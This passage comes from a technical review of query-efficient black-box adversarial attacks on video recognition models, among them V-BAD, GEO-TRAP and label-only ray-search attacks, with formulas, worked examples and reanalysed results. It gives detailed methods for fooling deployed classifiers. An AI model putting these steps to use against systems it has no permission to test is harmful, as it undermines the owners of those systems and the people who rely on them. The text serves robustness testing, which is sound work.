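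1. The attacker passes every frame through three public image networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169) and computes which pixel changes would move the networks' internal features towards a goal. In a targeted attack the goal is the features of a clip from the target class. In an untargeted attack it is random noise. The signs of these changes, averaged over the networks, give a rough direction for the whole clip.
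2. An 8 by 8 grid cuts each frame into 64 patches. The piece of the rough direction inside a patch becomes that patch's pattern, scaled to length 1.
3. NES estimates one weight per pattern, using 24 pairs of queries to the video model.
4. The attacker multiplies each pattern by its weight, adds the results together, and takes the usual sign step and projection.

A 32-frame clip has 2,048 patches, so NES searches over 2,048 weights instead of millions of pixel values. The attack also masks random parts of the image features at each iteration so that it doesn't generate the same patterns every time.

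Write $u_m$ for the pattern of patch $m$ and $g$ for the true gradient. The slope of the loss along a pattern is $u_m \cdot g$, so with perfect measurements the estimate would be

$$\hat g = \sum_m (u_m \cdot g)\,u_m .$$

The patches don't overlap, so the patterns are perpendicular to one another. The sum is therefore the projection of the gradient $g$ onto the space the patterns span, which is the closest vector to $g$ that any choice of weights can produce. With one patch per pixel value, the projection would be $g$ itself. Larger patches leave fewer weights to measure but approximate $g$ more coarsely.

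#### Why directions that point the wrong way still help

Jiang and colleagues compared the image models' rough directions with the true gradient on 50 UCF-101 clips and found an average cosine of −0.00027, meaning the directions pointed very slightly away from the gradient. The attack still worked best with these directions.

A pattern is useful even if the loss falls along it, because the measured slope is then negative, and multiplying the pattern by a negative weight reverses its direction. The inner product of the projection with the gradient is $\sum_m (u_m \cdot g)^2$, which can't be negative. A pattern is useless only if it is perpendicular to the gradient inside its patch.

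For example, two patches of two values each might have a true gradient of $(3, 1, -2, -1)$ and a rough direction of $(-1, -1, -1, -1)$. The cosine between them is −0.13. The first patch of the rough direction has the wrong sign, so a weight of −2 changes it to $(2, 2)$. The second has the right sign, and a weight of 1.5 changes it to $(-1.5, -1.5)$. The corrected direction, $(2, 2, -1.5, -1.5)$, has a cosine of 0.91 with the gradient.

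Jiang and colleagues suggest that the negative average reflects a large gap between image and video models. But the value is tiny, and a single random direction in a space of 4.8 million values typically has a cosine of about 0.00046, either positive or negative. The average is very weak evidence about how useful the individual patches are.

#### Fewer weights do not make a better estimate

The drop from millions of values to 2,048 weights looks like the source of the saving, but the square-root rule for NES shows otherwise. Suppose the patterns were random signs. The projection onto $M$ such patterns would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{M/d}$ with the gradient, and NES with $k$ pairs would recover the projection with a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/(k+M)}$. Multiplied together, these give

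$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{d}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+M}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \qquad \text{when } k \text{ is much smaller than } M .$$

The number of patches cancels out because a smaller space is easier to search but contains less of the gradient. The attacker therefore gains only if the patterns capture more of the gradient than random ones would.

With random patterns, the rule predicts a cosine of 0.0022 for V-BAD's 24 pairs. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.0047, about twice as much. An attacker using random patterns would need more than four times as many pairs to match that.

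This prediction is calculated from the rule and is not a result in the paper. It assumes 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Jiang and colleagues give neither the frame size nor the model for this measurement, but the rule closely matches their plain NES result at that size, which supports the assumption. For the recurrent model, which takes only one frame in five, the rule would give about 0.007.

They also tested a variant that groups values at random and gives every value in a group the same sign. Under the rule, it should do no better than random patterns, but its cosine was 0.0035. Either the rule misses something about real gradients or the variant used a larger batch of queries. The paper does not specify the batch size for this variant.

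#### Results

Jiang and colleagues ran an ablation on 20 UCF-101 classes, changing one part of their attack at a time. The complete attack succeeded on every clip, with an average of 49,797 queries. Using one image network instead of three raised the average to 57,361, and grouping values at random instead of by patch raised it to 77,881. Replacing the image models' directions with random signs lowered the success rate to 95% and raised the average to 107,499. That is roughly double the complete attack's average, as expected from a halved cosine.

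Setting every sign to plus appeared to work almost as well as using the image models, with an average of 51,786 queries, but it succeeded on only 70% of the clips, and the averages leave out failures. If each failure counts as the full 300,000 queries, the all-plus version averages about 126,000 queries and the random-sign version about 117,000.

The main experiment used one clip per class, a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 300,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with success rates in brackets. "Random groups" is the variant with random grouping and constant signs.

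| Attack, model and dataset | Plain NES | Random groups | V-BAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, I3D, UCF-101 | 104,986 (96.0%) | 67,909 (96.0%) | 60,687 (98.0%) |
| Targeted, I3D, HMDB-51 | 62,744 (96.8%) | 40,824 (96.1%) | 34,260 (96.8%) |
| Targeted, I3D, Kinetics-400 | 84,380 (97.0%) | 63,761 (98.0%) | 54,528 (100%) |
| Targeted, recurrent, UCF-101 | 159,723 (60.4%) | 147,322 (45.5%) | 84,294 (93.1%) |
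| Targeted, recurrent, HMDB-51 | 72,697 (90.2%) | 67,037 (82.4%) | 44,944 (98.0%) |
| Targeted, recurrent, Kinetics-400 | 117,368 (85.0%) | 109,314 (73.0%) | 70,897 (97.0%) |
| Untargeted, I3D, UCF-101 | 11,571 (98.0%) | 5,143 (98.0%) | 3,642 (100%) |
| Untargeted, I3D, HMDB-51 | 4,162 (100%) | 1,863 (100%) | 1,152 (100%) |
| Untargeted, I3D, Kinetics-400 | 3,167 (100%) | 1,496 (100%) | 1,012 (100%) |
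| Untargeted, recurrent, UCF-101 | 12,628 (100%) | 8,674 (100%) | 784 (100%) |
| Untargeted, recurrent, HMDB-51 | 1,013 (100%) | 684 (100%) | 197 (100%) |
| Untargeted, recurrent, Kinetics-400 | 1,480 (100%) | 1,181 (100%) | 293 (100%) |

V-BAD needed the fewest queries in every row. In untargeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101, plain NES used 3.2 times as many queries as V-BAD. Some of that gap comes from the batch size, because plain NES used 96 queries per step and V-BAD only 48. Halving the batch divides NES's progress per step by $\sqrt{2}$ but also halves the queries per step. By this estimate, plain NES with 48 queries per step would have needed about 8,200 queries in all, a little over twice as many as V-BAD.

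The image models helped V-BAD far more against the recurrent network than against I3D. On UCF-101, V-BAD needed 784 queries to fool the recurrent network, compared with 8,674 for random groups. Against I3D, the counts were 3,642 and 5,143. The recurrent network reads each frame with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, which is similar to the ResNet-50 that supplies some of V-BAD's directions. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to this similarity. A tester whose model contains a public image network can therefore expect V-BAD to need unusually few queries to fool it.

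### The motion-excited sampler: directions shaped by movement

V-BAD computes its directions one frame at a time, so they contain no information about motion. Zhang and colleagues designed their sampler on the assumption that pixels moving together should change together. Their attack keeps the two-query bandit update and the margin loss, and replaces only the random direction.

The attacker first makes motion maps, which record each pixel's horizontal and vertical movement. To save space, compressed video files store many frames as blocks copied from an earlier frame, with motion vectors recording how far each block moved. The attacker can make the maps from these vectors or from optical flow, which an algorithm estimates separately for every pixel. Zhang and colleagues divide the clip into 12-frame intervals and make one map for each, covering the movement over the whole interval.

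At each step the attacker draws a fresh picture of random noise $r$ and uses a motion map $m$ to rearrange it:

$$r_s[x, y] = r\big[m[x, y]\big] .$$

The movement value at each pixel determines which position in the noise picture supplies its noise. Suppose a row of six pixels has movements 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, and the noise at positions 0, 1 and 2 is 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9. Pixels with movement 0 get 0.4 and pixels with movement 2 get 0.9, so the noise for the row is 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4.

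The sampler gives all pixels with the same movement the same noise value in each colour channel, so a still background gets one value per channel. Zhang and colleagues call this warping, although the noise doesn't move with the objects. In effect, the sampler cuts the clip into patches along the edges of moving regions. It chooses a new set of maps at random every ten steps, so the patches vary.

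#### Results against V-BAD and the bandit attack

Zhang and colleagues ran their own attack and V-BAD on the same two models, I3D and TSN2D. TSN2D applies an image network to sampled frames and combines the results. They set the bound at 0.03, tighter than in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and counted each failure as the full 60,000 queries. The sampler figures below are for motion vectors.

| Model and dataset | Bandit attack | V-BAD | Sampler |
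|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Something-Something V2 | 968 (100%) | 7,239 (97.7%) | 592 (100%) |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 4,549 (99.8%) | 5,064 (100%) | 3,915 (100%) |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 3,697 (99.0%) | 4,047 (99.8%) | 2,717 (99.0%) |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 10,590 (89.1%) | 8,819 (97.0%) | 4,748 (98.0%) |
| TSN2D, Something-Something V2 | 435 (99.4%) | 495 (100%) | 244 (100%) |
| TSN2D, HMDB-51 | 4,261 (100%) | 2,405 (100%) | 831 (100%) |
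| TSN2D, Kinetics-400 | 6,149 (97.5%) | 2,623 (99.8%) | 1,715 (99.8%) |
| TSN2D, UCF-101 | 24,890 (66.3%) | 17,638 (91.1%) | 5,353 (99.0%) |

The sampler needed the fewest queries in all eight rows. The bandit attack, which came from image research, beat V-BAD in four rows, three of them on I3D. Reusing measurements from earlier steps evidently helped about as much on I3D as using image models did. V-BAD did better on TSN2D, which is built from an ImageNet-trained image network.

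The choice of loss complicates the comparison with V-BAD. The margin loss uses the runner-up label's score, but Jiang and colleagues designed V-BAD for an API that returns only the top label and its score. Zhang and colleagues don't say which loss they used for V-BAD. When they attacked I3D on UCF-101, changing only the loss in their own attack made a larger difference than the gap between their attack and V-BAD.

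In targeted attacks with a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 200,000 queries, the sampler needed fewer than 25,000 queries on Something-Something V2, while V-BAD needed 71,791 against I3D and 52,182 against TSN2D. On HMDB-51 with TSN2D, the sampler used about half as many queries as V-BAD and succeeded on 92% of clips, compared with 65% for V-BAD.

#### Does the movement itself matter?

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of generating noise for attacks on I3D, using 30 UCF-101 classes. Independent noise in each frame took 15,798 queries on average, the same noise repeated in every frame took 22,908, and their sampler, which uses the movement in the video, took 6,876. They then kept the location of the moving pixels but replaced the movements with arbitrary values. Random numbers took 13,773 queries and consecutive numbers took 11,471. Knowing where something moves was therefore not enough to match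 the sampler, and the attack worked best when neighbouring pixels with the same movement shared a value.

These tests do not separate the effect of movement from that of block structure. Each motion vector covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so most neighbouring pixels share a value whatever the clip shows. Optical flow varies from pixel to pixel, and it needed more queries than motion vectors in seven of the eight main comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that larger regions describe the movement more clearly. Their ablations don't include a fixed grid of 16 by 16 pixel blocks with the same update, which would have shown how much the movement adds.

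The baseline in these tests also seems weak. On Kinetics-400, independent noise took 11,416 queries on an 80-class subset, while the bandit attack in the main table took 3,697 on the full set of classes. Motion saved 73% of the queries in the ablation, but only 27% when compared with the bandit attack.

The attack has trouble when a clip contains little clear movement. Zhang and colleagues show failures on a weather presenter and on a swimmer who fills only a small part of the frame. The attack also failed on a golf clip that the model classified with a confidence of 0.9999. On two clips, the researchers adjusted the start and length of the intervals to follow the action more closely, which saved over 10,000 queries on one and over 30,000 on the other, but they had no automatic way to do this.

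The attack also disturbs the apparent motion in the clips. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on optical flow from Something-Something V2. Its accuracy was 40.6% on flow from the original clips and 12.4% on flow from the adversarial ones, even though the attack had never queried it. Adding a second network that takes optical flow, as in the full version of I3D, therefore does not guarantee protection. The study did not test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the attack's particular pattern.

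### GEO-TRAP: one noise frame, moved and resized

The movement in the original clip may not be the best guide to a perturbation that confuses the model. Li and colleagues made this argument for GEO-TRAP, which draws its own changes over time instead of measuring them. At each step, the attacker draws one frame of random noise and gives every frame of the clip its own copy, shifted and resized by random amounts. In frame $t$, the noise at position $(u, v)$ moves to

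$$\begin{pmatrix} p \\ q \end{pmatrix} = s_t \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} a_t \\ b_t \end{pmatrix},$$

where $s_t$ sets the size and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the shift. Parts of a frame that the moved noise does not cover remain zero.

A standard C3D clip has 602,112 values. A noise frame the size of one video frame has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, and three parameters for each of the clip's 16 frames add 48. The attacker therefore draws 37,680 random numbers instead of 602,112, a nearly sixteenfold reduction. Li and colleagues state the number of frames but not their size, so this calculation uses the standard C3D input size.

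Using fewer numbers explains little of GEO-TRAP's query saving by itself. Repeating one unchanged noise frame needs even fewer, 37,632, but did worse than independent noise when Zhang and colleagues tested it on I3D with UCF-101. GEO-TRAP also draws new parameters at every step, so its running estimate combines many different arrangements and still has 602,112 values. As with V-BAD's patches, the saving must come from directions that match the gradient better.

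#### The update and its sign

GEO-TRAP uses the same two-query update as the sampler. In the notation of the bandit update, $v$ is the running estimate, $u$ is now the drawn direction for the whole clip, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the estimate changes. Li and colleagues define a second loss, $-v \cdot g$, which falls as the estimate lines up with the true gradient $g$. The change in this loss along $u$ is

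$$\Delta = \frac{\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x'+\eta(v-\delta u)\big)-\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(x'+\eta(v+\delta u)\big)}{\eta\,\delta}\,u, \qquad v \leftarrow v-\beta\Delta .$$

If the adversarial loss is higher on the $v+\delta u$ side, the fraction is negative, so subtracting $\beta\Delta$ adds a positive multiple of $u$ to the estimate, as it should.

The paper's pseudocode has a sign error that the equation does not. It takes the two losses in the opposite order but still subtracts the result. An attack programmed that way would push its estimate away from the gradient and raise the loss it is meant to lower. It would probably fail on most clips, and the tester could mistake the failure for robustness in the model.

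#### Results against the sampler

Li and colleagues trained four models on 16-frame clips and attacked them by changing each pixel value by at most 10 steps (0.039). Like Zhang and colleagues, they allowed 60,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 200,000 for targeted ones, and they again included failed attacks in the averages. Each cell gives the sampler's result first and GEO-TRAP's second.

| Attack and dataset | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
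|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Jester | 4,549 (99.0%); 1,602 (100%) | 1,906 (100%); 521 (100%) | 6,269 (91.3%); 3,315 (92.4%) | 3,029 (99.4%); 1,599 (100%) |
| Untargeted, UCF-101 | 14,336 (81.6%); 11,490 (86.2%) | 4,673 (97.2%); 1,547 (98.8%) | 20,369 (75.8%); 17,716 (76.1%) | 7,400 (94.4%); 4,887 (97.4%) |
| Targeted, Jester | 26,704 (98.2%); 6,198 (100%) | 33,087 (100%); 7,788 (100%) | 63,721 (80.9%); 41,294 (92.6%) | 39,037 (90.7%); 19,542 (98.2%) |
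| Targeted, UCF-101 | 100,467 (71.1%); 71,820 (85.8%) | 57,126 (86.0%); 21,878 (95.0%) | 151,409 (31.6%); 141,629 (40.0%) | 96,498 (59.6%); 76,708 (74.6%) |

GEO-TRAP used fewer queries in all 16 comparisons, but the saving ranged from 6% to 77%. The paper's abstract gives a saving of about 73.55% for Jester, which the text links to targeted attacks. In the table, the savings for those attacks range from 35% on TPN to 77% on C3D and average 60%.

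Li and colleagues ran the targeted attack on I3D five times, using Jester and a bound of 16 steps. The sampler averaged 23,746 queries and GEO-TRAP averaged 8,912. GEO-TRAP's runs ranged from 5,758 to 11,782 queries, so its lead in this setting was well beyond chance. The other results in the table come from single runs, so a difference as small as the 6% on TPN could easily be luck.

The perturbation bound mattered about as much as the choice of attack. In targeted attacks on I3D with UCF-101, GEO-TRAP averaged 91,773 queries with a bound of 8 steps, 76,708 with 10 and 44,400 with 16. The sampler with a bound of 16 steps took 70,707 queries and succeeded on 75.0% of clips, slightly better than GEO-TRAP with 10.

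#### Where the saving comes from

Li and colleagues also measured the cosine between the estimated and true gradients on 1,000 clips. They compared GEO-TRAP with the sampler, independent noise in each frame, and one noise frame repeated throughout. GEO-TRAP had the highest cosine on both datasets and with every loss tested, but they published the results only as charts without numerical values.

They measured the cosine after the first step so that every attack had the same true gradient. If the running estimate starts at zero, as in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the cosine at that point depends only on the one direction drawn. The test therefore shows that GEO-TRAP draws better directions, but not how well the estimate improves over thousands of steps.

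Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structure over time, which may disrupt the motion that the model relies on. Their comparison of different transformations offers another explanation. These are the average query counts for untargeted attacks on Jester:

| Transformation | Parameters per frame | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resize only | 1 | 1,407 | 325 | 3,574 | 1,239 |
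| Shift only | 2 | 3,340 | 1,316 | 5,305 | 3,943 |
| Shift and resize | 3 | 1,602 | 521 | 3,315 | 1,599 |
| Shift, resize and rotate | 4 | 1,621 | 532 | 3,746 | 1,629 |
| Any affine change | 6 | 2,716 | 1,057 | 4,579 | 2,679 |

Li and colleagues conclude that extra parameters enlarge the search without helping. But the number of parameters can't fully explain the results, because shifting alone uses fewer parameters than shifting and resizing together, yet did worse on every model. Resizing seems to be the useful part. On its own, it needed fewer queries than the standard version in 9 of 12 comparisons, counting the targeted attacks on Jester and the untargeted ones on UCF-101.

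Enlarging noise gives neighbouring pixels similar values, much as V-BAD's patches and the motion blocks do. GEO-TRAP also draws each frame's parameters independently, so the noise changes size abruptly between frames. Much of its advantage may therefore come from coarser noise within each frame. Resizing the noise by the same amount in every frame could test this. Coarser noise is probably not the full explanation, since shifting the noise without resizing it beat the sampler on three of the four models on both datasets.

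### How the three attacks compare

None of the three original papers tests all the attacks together, but all three include an untargeted attack on I3D with UCF-101, which is the closest they come to a common test.

| Experiment | Bound in pixel steps | Accuracy of I3D | V-BAD | Sampler | GEO-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 12.75 | 91.3% | 3,642 | not tested | not tested |
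| Zhang and colleagues | 7.65 | 93.6% | 8,819 | 4,748 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | 71.7% | not tested | 7,400 | 4,887 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. The sampler needed more queries in Li and colleagues' experiment than in its inventors' own, even though the bound was looser. The two experiments used different I3D models, as their accuracies show, and probably different clips. V-BAD's average of 3,642 queries in the first row doesn't make it the best attack, because it had the loosest bound and the average leaves out failures.

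Ramesh Babu and colleagues list all three attacks on the same four models in their 2025 paper. These are their figures for UCF-101:

| Model | V-BAD | Sampler | GEO-TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 2,803 (84%) | 5,187 (83%) | 3,782 (88%) |
| TSN | 2,450 (84%) | 4,744 (78%) | 3,782 (75%) |
| C3D | 4,890 (75%) | 8,132 (62%) | 7,045 (75%) |
| SlowFast | 4,089 (77%) | 5,166 (77%) | 4,334 (84%) |

V-BAD has the lowest query count on every model here, and also on every model in Ramesh Babu and colleagues' HMDB-51 results. This reverses the order in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It is unclear where these numbers come from. Ramesh Babu and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 queries, but some of the averages they list for other attacks exceed it, reaching up to 14,160, so at least those must come from runs with a different limit.

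The safest ranking is GEO-TRAP ahead of the sampler, because it needed fewer queries in both sets of experiments. V-BAD's rank is unsettled and probably depends on how closely the target resembles public image networks. The practical course for a tester is to run more than one of these attacks on the target model, with the same clips, loss and bound, and record the lowest query count for each clip.

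The papers also disagree about whether more accurate models are harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are, while Jiang and colleagues suggest that low accuracy made targeted attacks on their recurrent model harder. In Li and colleagues' experiments on UCF-101, SlowFast was both the most accurate model, at 85.4%, and the easiest to attack. A model's robustness therefore has to be tested directly rather than inferred from its accuracy on clean clips.

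### Later attacks on the same principle

More recent attacks also search a smaller or more structured space, often by altering only part of the clip. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) combines gradient estimation with learned agents that choose which frames and regions to attack. Ramesh Babu and colleagues' attack follows this approach. One agent selects frames, and another selects a large patch in each frame and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds a fixed distortion there, measures the drop in the model's score, and finally removes any unnecessary changes.

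Using blacked-out pixels as the distortion, this attack fooled SlowFast on 94% of the UCF-101 clips after an average of 419 queries. The three older attacks needed far more queries, but the results aren't directly comparable. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report the average change over the whole clip and set no limit on the change to a single pixel, unlike attacks with an L-infinity bound. Their average query count also covers only the test videos, although the agents needed feedback from the target model during training.

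*TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) reduces the search most drastically. It builds the perturbation by multiplying four lists of numbers, one each for width, height, colour and time. For a C3D clip, that leaves 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers to search. TenAd needs only the predicted label. The attack in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) alters video frames consistently over time to mislead a model that locates body joints. Its feedback is object keypoint similarity, which measures how closely two sets of joint positions match, rather than a class label.

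## Attacks that read only the label or change only some frames

V-BAD, the motion-excited sampler and GEO-TRAP all need the model's scores. If an API returns only labels, the attacker can estimate the scores by adding random noise to the input and counting the labels returned, as Ilyas and colleagues did, but this takes a very large number of queries. Measuring how much an input must change before its label changes takes fewer. Several attacks on video use this measurement and reduce queries further by changing only some frames, or only part of each frame.

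### Turning labels into a distance

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, developed Opt-attack for still images. The attacker starts at the original input $x$, moves in a straight line in some direction $\theta$, and records the distance at which the label changes. If $f$ is the label that the model returns and $y$ is the correct one, this boundary distance is

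$$D(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\Big(x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big) \ne y\Big\}.$$

In a targeted attack, $f$ must equal the target label. The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest $D$. The adversarial example is the point where the line in that direction crosses the boundary.

A label jumps from one class to another, but the boundary distance usually changes only slightly when the direction does. The attacker can therefore estimate a gradient from it, as with a score. For a random direction $u$ and a small tilt $\beta$, the update is

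$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{D(\theta+\beta u)-D(\theta)}{\beta}\,u .$$

Cheng and colleagues average the estimate over 20 random directions and search for a suitable step size $\eta$ each time.

To measure the distance, the attacker first queries the model at equal steps along the line until the label changes. A binary search then repeatedly halves the last step, keeping the half that contains the change. A random direction might never reach another class, so the attacker starts with a line towards an input that the model already assigns to a different class, which guarantees that the label changes somewhere along the line.

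### A worked example with a straight boundary

Suppose an input has two values, $a$ and $b$, and the model returns "bowling" where $3a + 4b < 10$ and "archery" everywhere else. The original input is (0, 0). The nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of 2, but the attacker doesn't know this and starts in the direction (1, 0).

When the attacker searches in steps of length 1, the model returns "bowling" at distances 1, 2 and 3, and "archery" at 4. The attacker then runs a binary search, testing 3.5 (archery), 3.25 (bowling), 3.375 (archery) and 3.3125 (bowling). After these eight queries, the attacker knows that the boundary, which is at 3.33, lies between 3.3125 and 3.375.

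The attacker now tilts the direction to (1, 0.1) and measures a distance of 2.96. This is about 0.38 shorter than before, so the slope is −3.8. An update with $\eta = 0.2$ adds 0.76 to the second value of the original direction, giving (1, 0.76). The boundary in that direction is 2.08 away, close to the minimum of 2.

Most of the queries are used to measure distances precisely. Cheng and colleagues use a tilt of only 0.005, which in this example would shorten the distance by 0.022, so the binary search must be accurate to a few thousandths or its error will hide that change. To save queries, they start each new search at the last known distance, move in or out by 1% until the label switches, and then halve the gap. Here that takes about six queries per distance, or 120 for an estimate from 20 directions.

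*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces this to one query per direction by checking only whether the tilt brings the boundary closer. The attacker keeps the old distance, 3.33, and queries the model at that distance along the tilted line. If the model returns "archery", the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if it returns "bowling", the boundary is further away. The attacker doesn't learn how much the distance changes but can test many more directions with the same number of queries.

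Sign-OPT also needs fewer queries than Opt-attack on video. In tests by Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, Opt-attack took 1.7 to 6.6 times as many. The paper's printed formula for the untargeted case has the sign reversed. It gives +1 when the tilted point already has a wrong label, but the distance has shrunk in that case, so the sign should be −1.

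*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) proposes a faster label-only search method and analyses why it converges in fewer steps.

#### Query counts need a distance beside them

Opt-attack starts with an adversarial example, because its first search direction already leads to another class, and uses further queries to bring that example closer to the original. On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues reported an average L2 distance of 6.98 after 71,100 queries, 4.71 after 127,086 and 3.11 after 237,342. A white-box attack reached 1.94. The success rate was 100% in every case, so it can't be used to compare how well the attacks worked.

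An earlier label-only attack, a random walk along the decision boundary, reached a distance of 3.77 after 260,797 queries. Opt-attack reached a smaller distance with slightly fewer queries, and on handwritten digits it did so with about a third as many. It also worked on classifiers made of decision trees, which have no usable gradient even with full access to the model.

### The heuristic attack: fewer frames and smaller regions

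*Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extends Opt-attack to video by limiting which pixels the attack may change.

1. The attacker takes a clip of another class and computes its difference from the original. Adding the whole difference would turn the original into the other clip.
2. A saliency detector, an image-processing routine that marks the parts of a picture that stand out, selects 60% of each frame for an untargeted attack or 80% for a targeted one. This takes no queries.
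3. The attacker removes the difference from one frame at a time and queries the model. If the label is still wrong and its probability is high, that frame contributes little to the attack.
4. Starting with the least important frame, the attacker tries to drop frames permanently. After each attempt, the attacker checks the label and measures the boundary distance to see whether the perturbation has become too large.
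5. Opt-attack then improves the direction, using only the remaining pixels.

For example, the original might be a four-frame clip of bowling and the other clip one of archery. The model returns archery at 0.9 with frame 1 restored, 0.6 with frame 2 restored, and 0.8 with frame 4 restored, but it returns bowling with frame 3 restored. The attacker therefore tries to drop frame 1 from the attack first, then 4, then 2, and keeps frame 3 in it.

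The ranking uses the probability of the top label, so this attack is not strictly label-only. The distance measurements need only the label.

Wei and colleagues tested two networks, LRCN and C3D, on 16-frame clips. LRCN is a recurrent network on top of the image classifier Inception v3. Their C3D is a different network from the eight-layer C3D of 2014. They cite a later family of three-dimensional networks for it, and Wang and colleagues, who tested the same pair, describe theirs as a 3D ResNeXt. The table gives the median number of queries, and every attack had a success rate of 100%.

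| Network and dataset | Untargeted: Opt-attack | Untargeted: fewer frames | Untargeted: fewer frames and smaller regions | Targeted: Opt-attack | Targeted: fewer frames and smaller regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 17,997.5 | 16,292 | 12,940 | 207,944.5 | 167,217 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,359.5 | 14,713.5 | 8,421.5 | 445,279 | 399,655 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 14,509.5 | 13,536.5 | 10,616 | 205,286.5 | 144,917.5 |
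| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,655 | 15,369.5 | 13,311.5 | 224,414 | 206,120 |

According to the abstract, the full method cuts queries by more than 28% in untargeted attacks on both datasets. The table shows reductions of 28.1% and 31.9% on UCF-101. On HMDB-51, the reduction is 28.6% for LRCN but only 26.8% for C3D, so the claim holds in three of the four cases. Most of the reduction came from the smaller regions. Dropping frames alone reduced queries by between 7% and 18% in three cases and increased them by 19% in the fourth.

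#### Why dropping frames made targeted attacks more expensive

In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, dropping frames without restricting the regions raised the median number of queries from 207,944.5 to 313,229, an increase of about half. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the search for frames, which used 39.75% of the queries. The attacker has to compute a new boundary distance each time it tries to drop a frame, and it repeats the search for each starting clip.

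If that share applies to this case, the search took about 124,500 queries and the rest of the attack about 188,700. The rest would then have used about 9% fewer queries than plain Opt-attack, a saving far too small to offset the search. In untargeted attacks, the search took only about 12% of the queries.

Adding the smaller regions brought the median number of queries for targeted attacks 8% to 29% below Opt-attack's. These savings are doubtful because the perturbations were often larger. On LRCN with HMDB-51, queries fell by 8%, but the average change per pixel rose from 3.9 to 12.8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Wei and colleagues suggest that the restricted directions led the attack into local minima, where it stopped early. Stopping early uses fewer queries but leaves a more visible change. The untargeted results don't have this problem, since the average change fell in three cases and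 stayed almost the same in the fourth.

### Learning which frames to change

Reinforcement learning can replace the frame-by-frame search. A small network, the agent, receives a description of the current situation (the state), makes a choice (the action) and gets a score for the result (the reward). Over many trials, training adjusts the agent towards choices that lead to higher rewards.

In *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Wei and Li (2020) present their attack as the first to use reinforcement learning against black-box video models. Wang and colleagues followed with an agent that drops one frame at a time. In June 2025, Ramesh Babu and colleagues presented an attack that trains two agents, one for frames and one for regions.

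| Agent | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Features of all the frames, from an image network | Select all the frames to change at once | Higher for frames that represent the clip and differ from each other, and for a small final perturbation |
| Wang and colleagues | Difference between the original and a clip of another class, in the pixels still in use | Drop one frame | +1 if the label stays wrong, 0 if the correct label returns, −1 for dropping the same frame twice |
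| Ramesh Babu and colleagues, frames | Current frame, summary of the clip, memory of earlier frames | Include or skip the frame | Higher for a small, representative selection and for a large drop in the correct class's score |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues, regions | Features of current and earlier frames | Select a large patch, then a smaller one inside it | Higher for patches that cover objects and motion, and for a large drop in the correct class's score |

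#### Selecting all the frames at once

Yan and colleagues' agent gives each frame a probability and selects frames at random according to those probabilities. The attack perturbs the selected frames with NES, using an image model's gradients as a starting point. Yan and colleagues also trained a version that gets no feedback from the target model and learns only from the videos and a preferred number of frames.

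With a limit of 30,000 queries, untargeted attacks gave these averages, with success rates in brackets:

| Network and dataset | Opt-attack | Heuristic attack | Agent without feedback | Agent with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 15,076 (74%) | 13,610 (79%) | 8,368 (83%) | 9,402 (86%) |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 9,033 (57%) | 9,460 (49%) | 4,132 (68%) | 6,132 (63%) |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 13,274 (76%) | 11,871 (78%) | 10,728 (94%) | 24,949 (98%) |
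| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,207 (62%) | 15,663 (66%) | 10,892 (68%) | 18,868 (64%) |

The version without feedback took the fewest queries in every row. The reward helps explain this, since it gives the agent almost no reason to save queries. A successful attack that takes between 15,000 and 30,000 queries earns 99.9% of what it would earn with fewer. With feedback, the agent mainly learned to keep the perturbation small, and it produced the smallest average change in three of the four rows.

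The table can't show how much frame selection contributed, because both agents use NES, which uses scores, while Opt-attack measures distances using only labels. Yan and colleagues compared their attack with and without the agent on 20 videos. The agent cut the average change from 6.5 steps to 1.9, but they did not report query counts for that test.

In targeted attacks with a limit of 60,000 queries, the agents succeeded on 32% to 41% of the clips, while Opt-attack and the heuristic attack never succeeded. The targeted medians in Wei and colleagues' own experiments ranged from about 145,000 to 567,000 queries, so the limit was too low for a typical run of either attack.

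#### Dropping frames one by one

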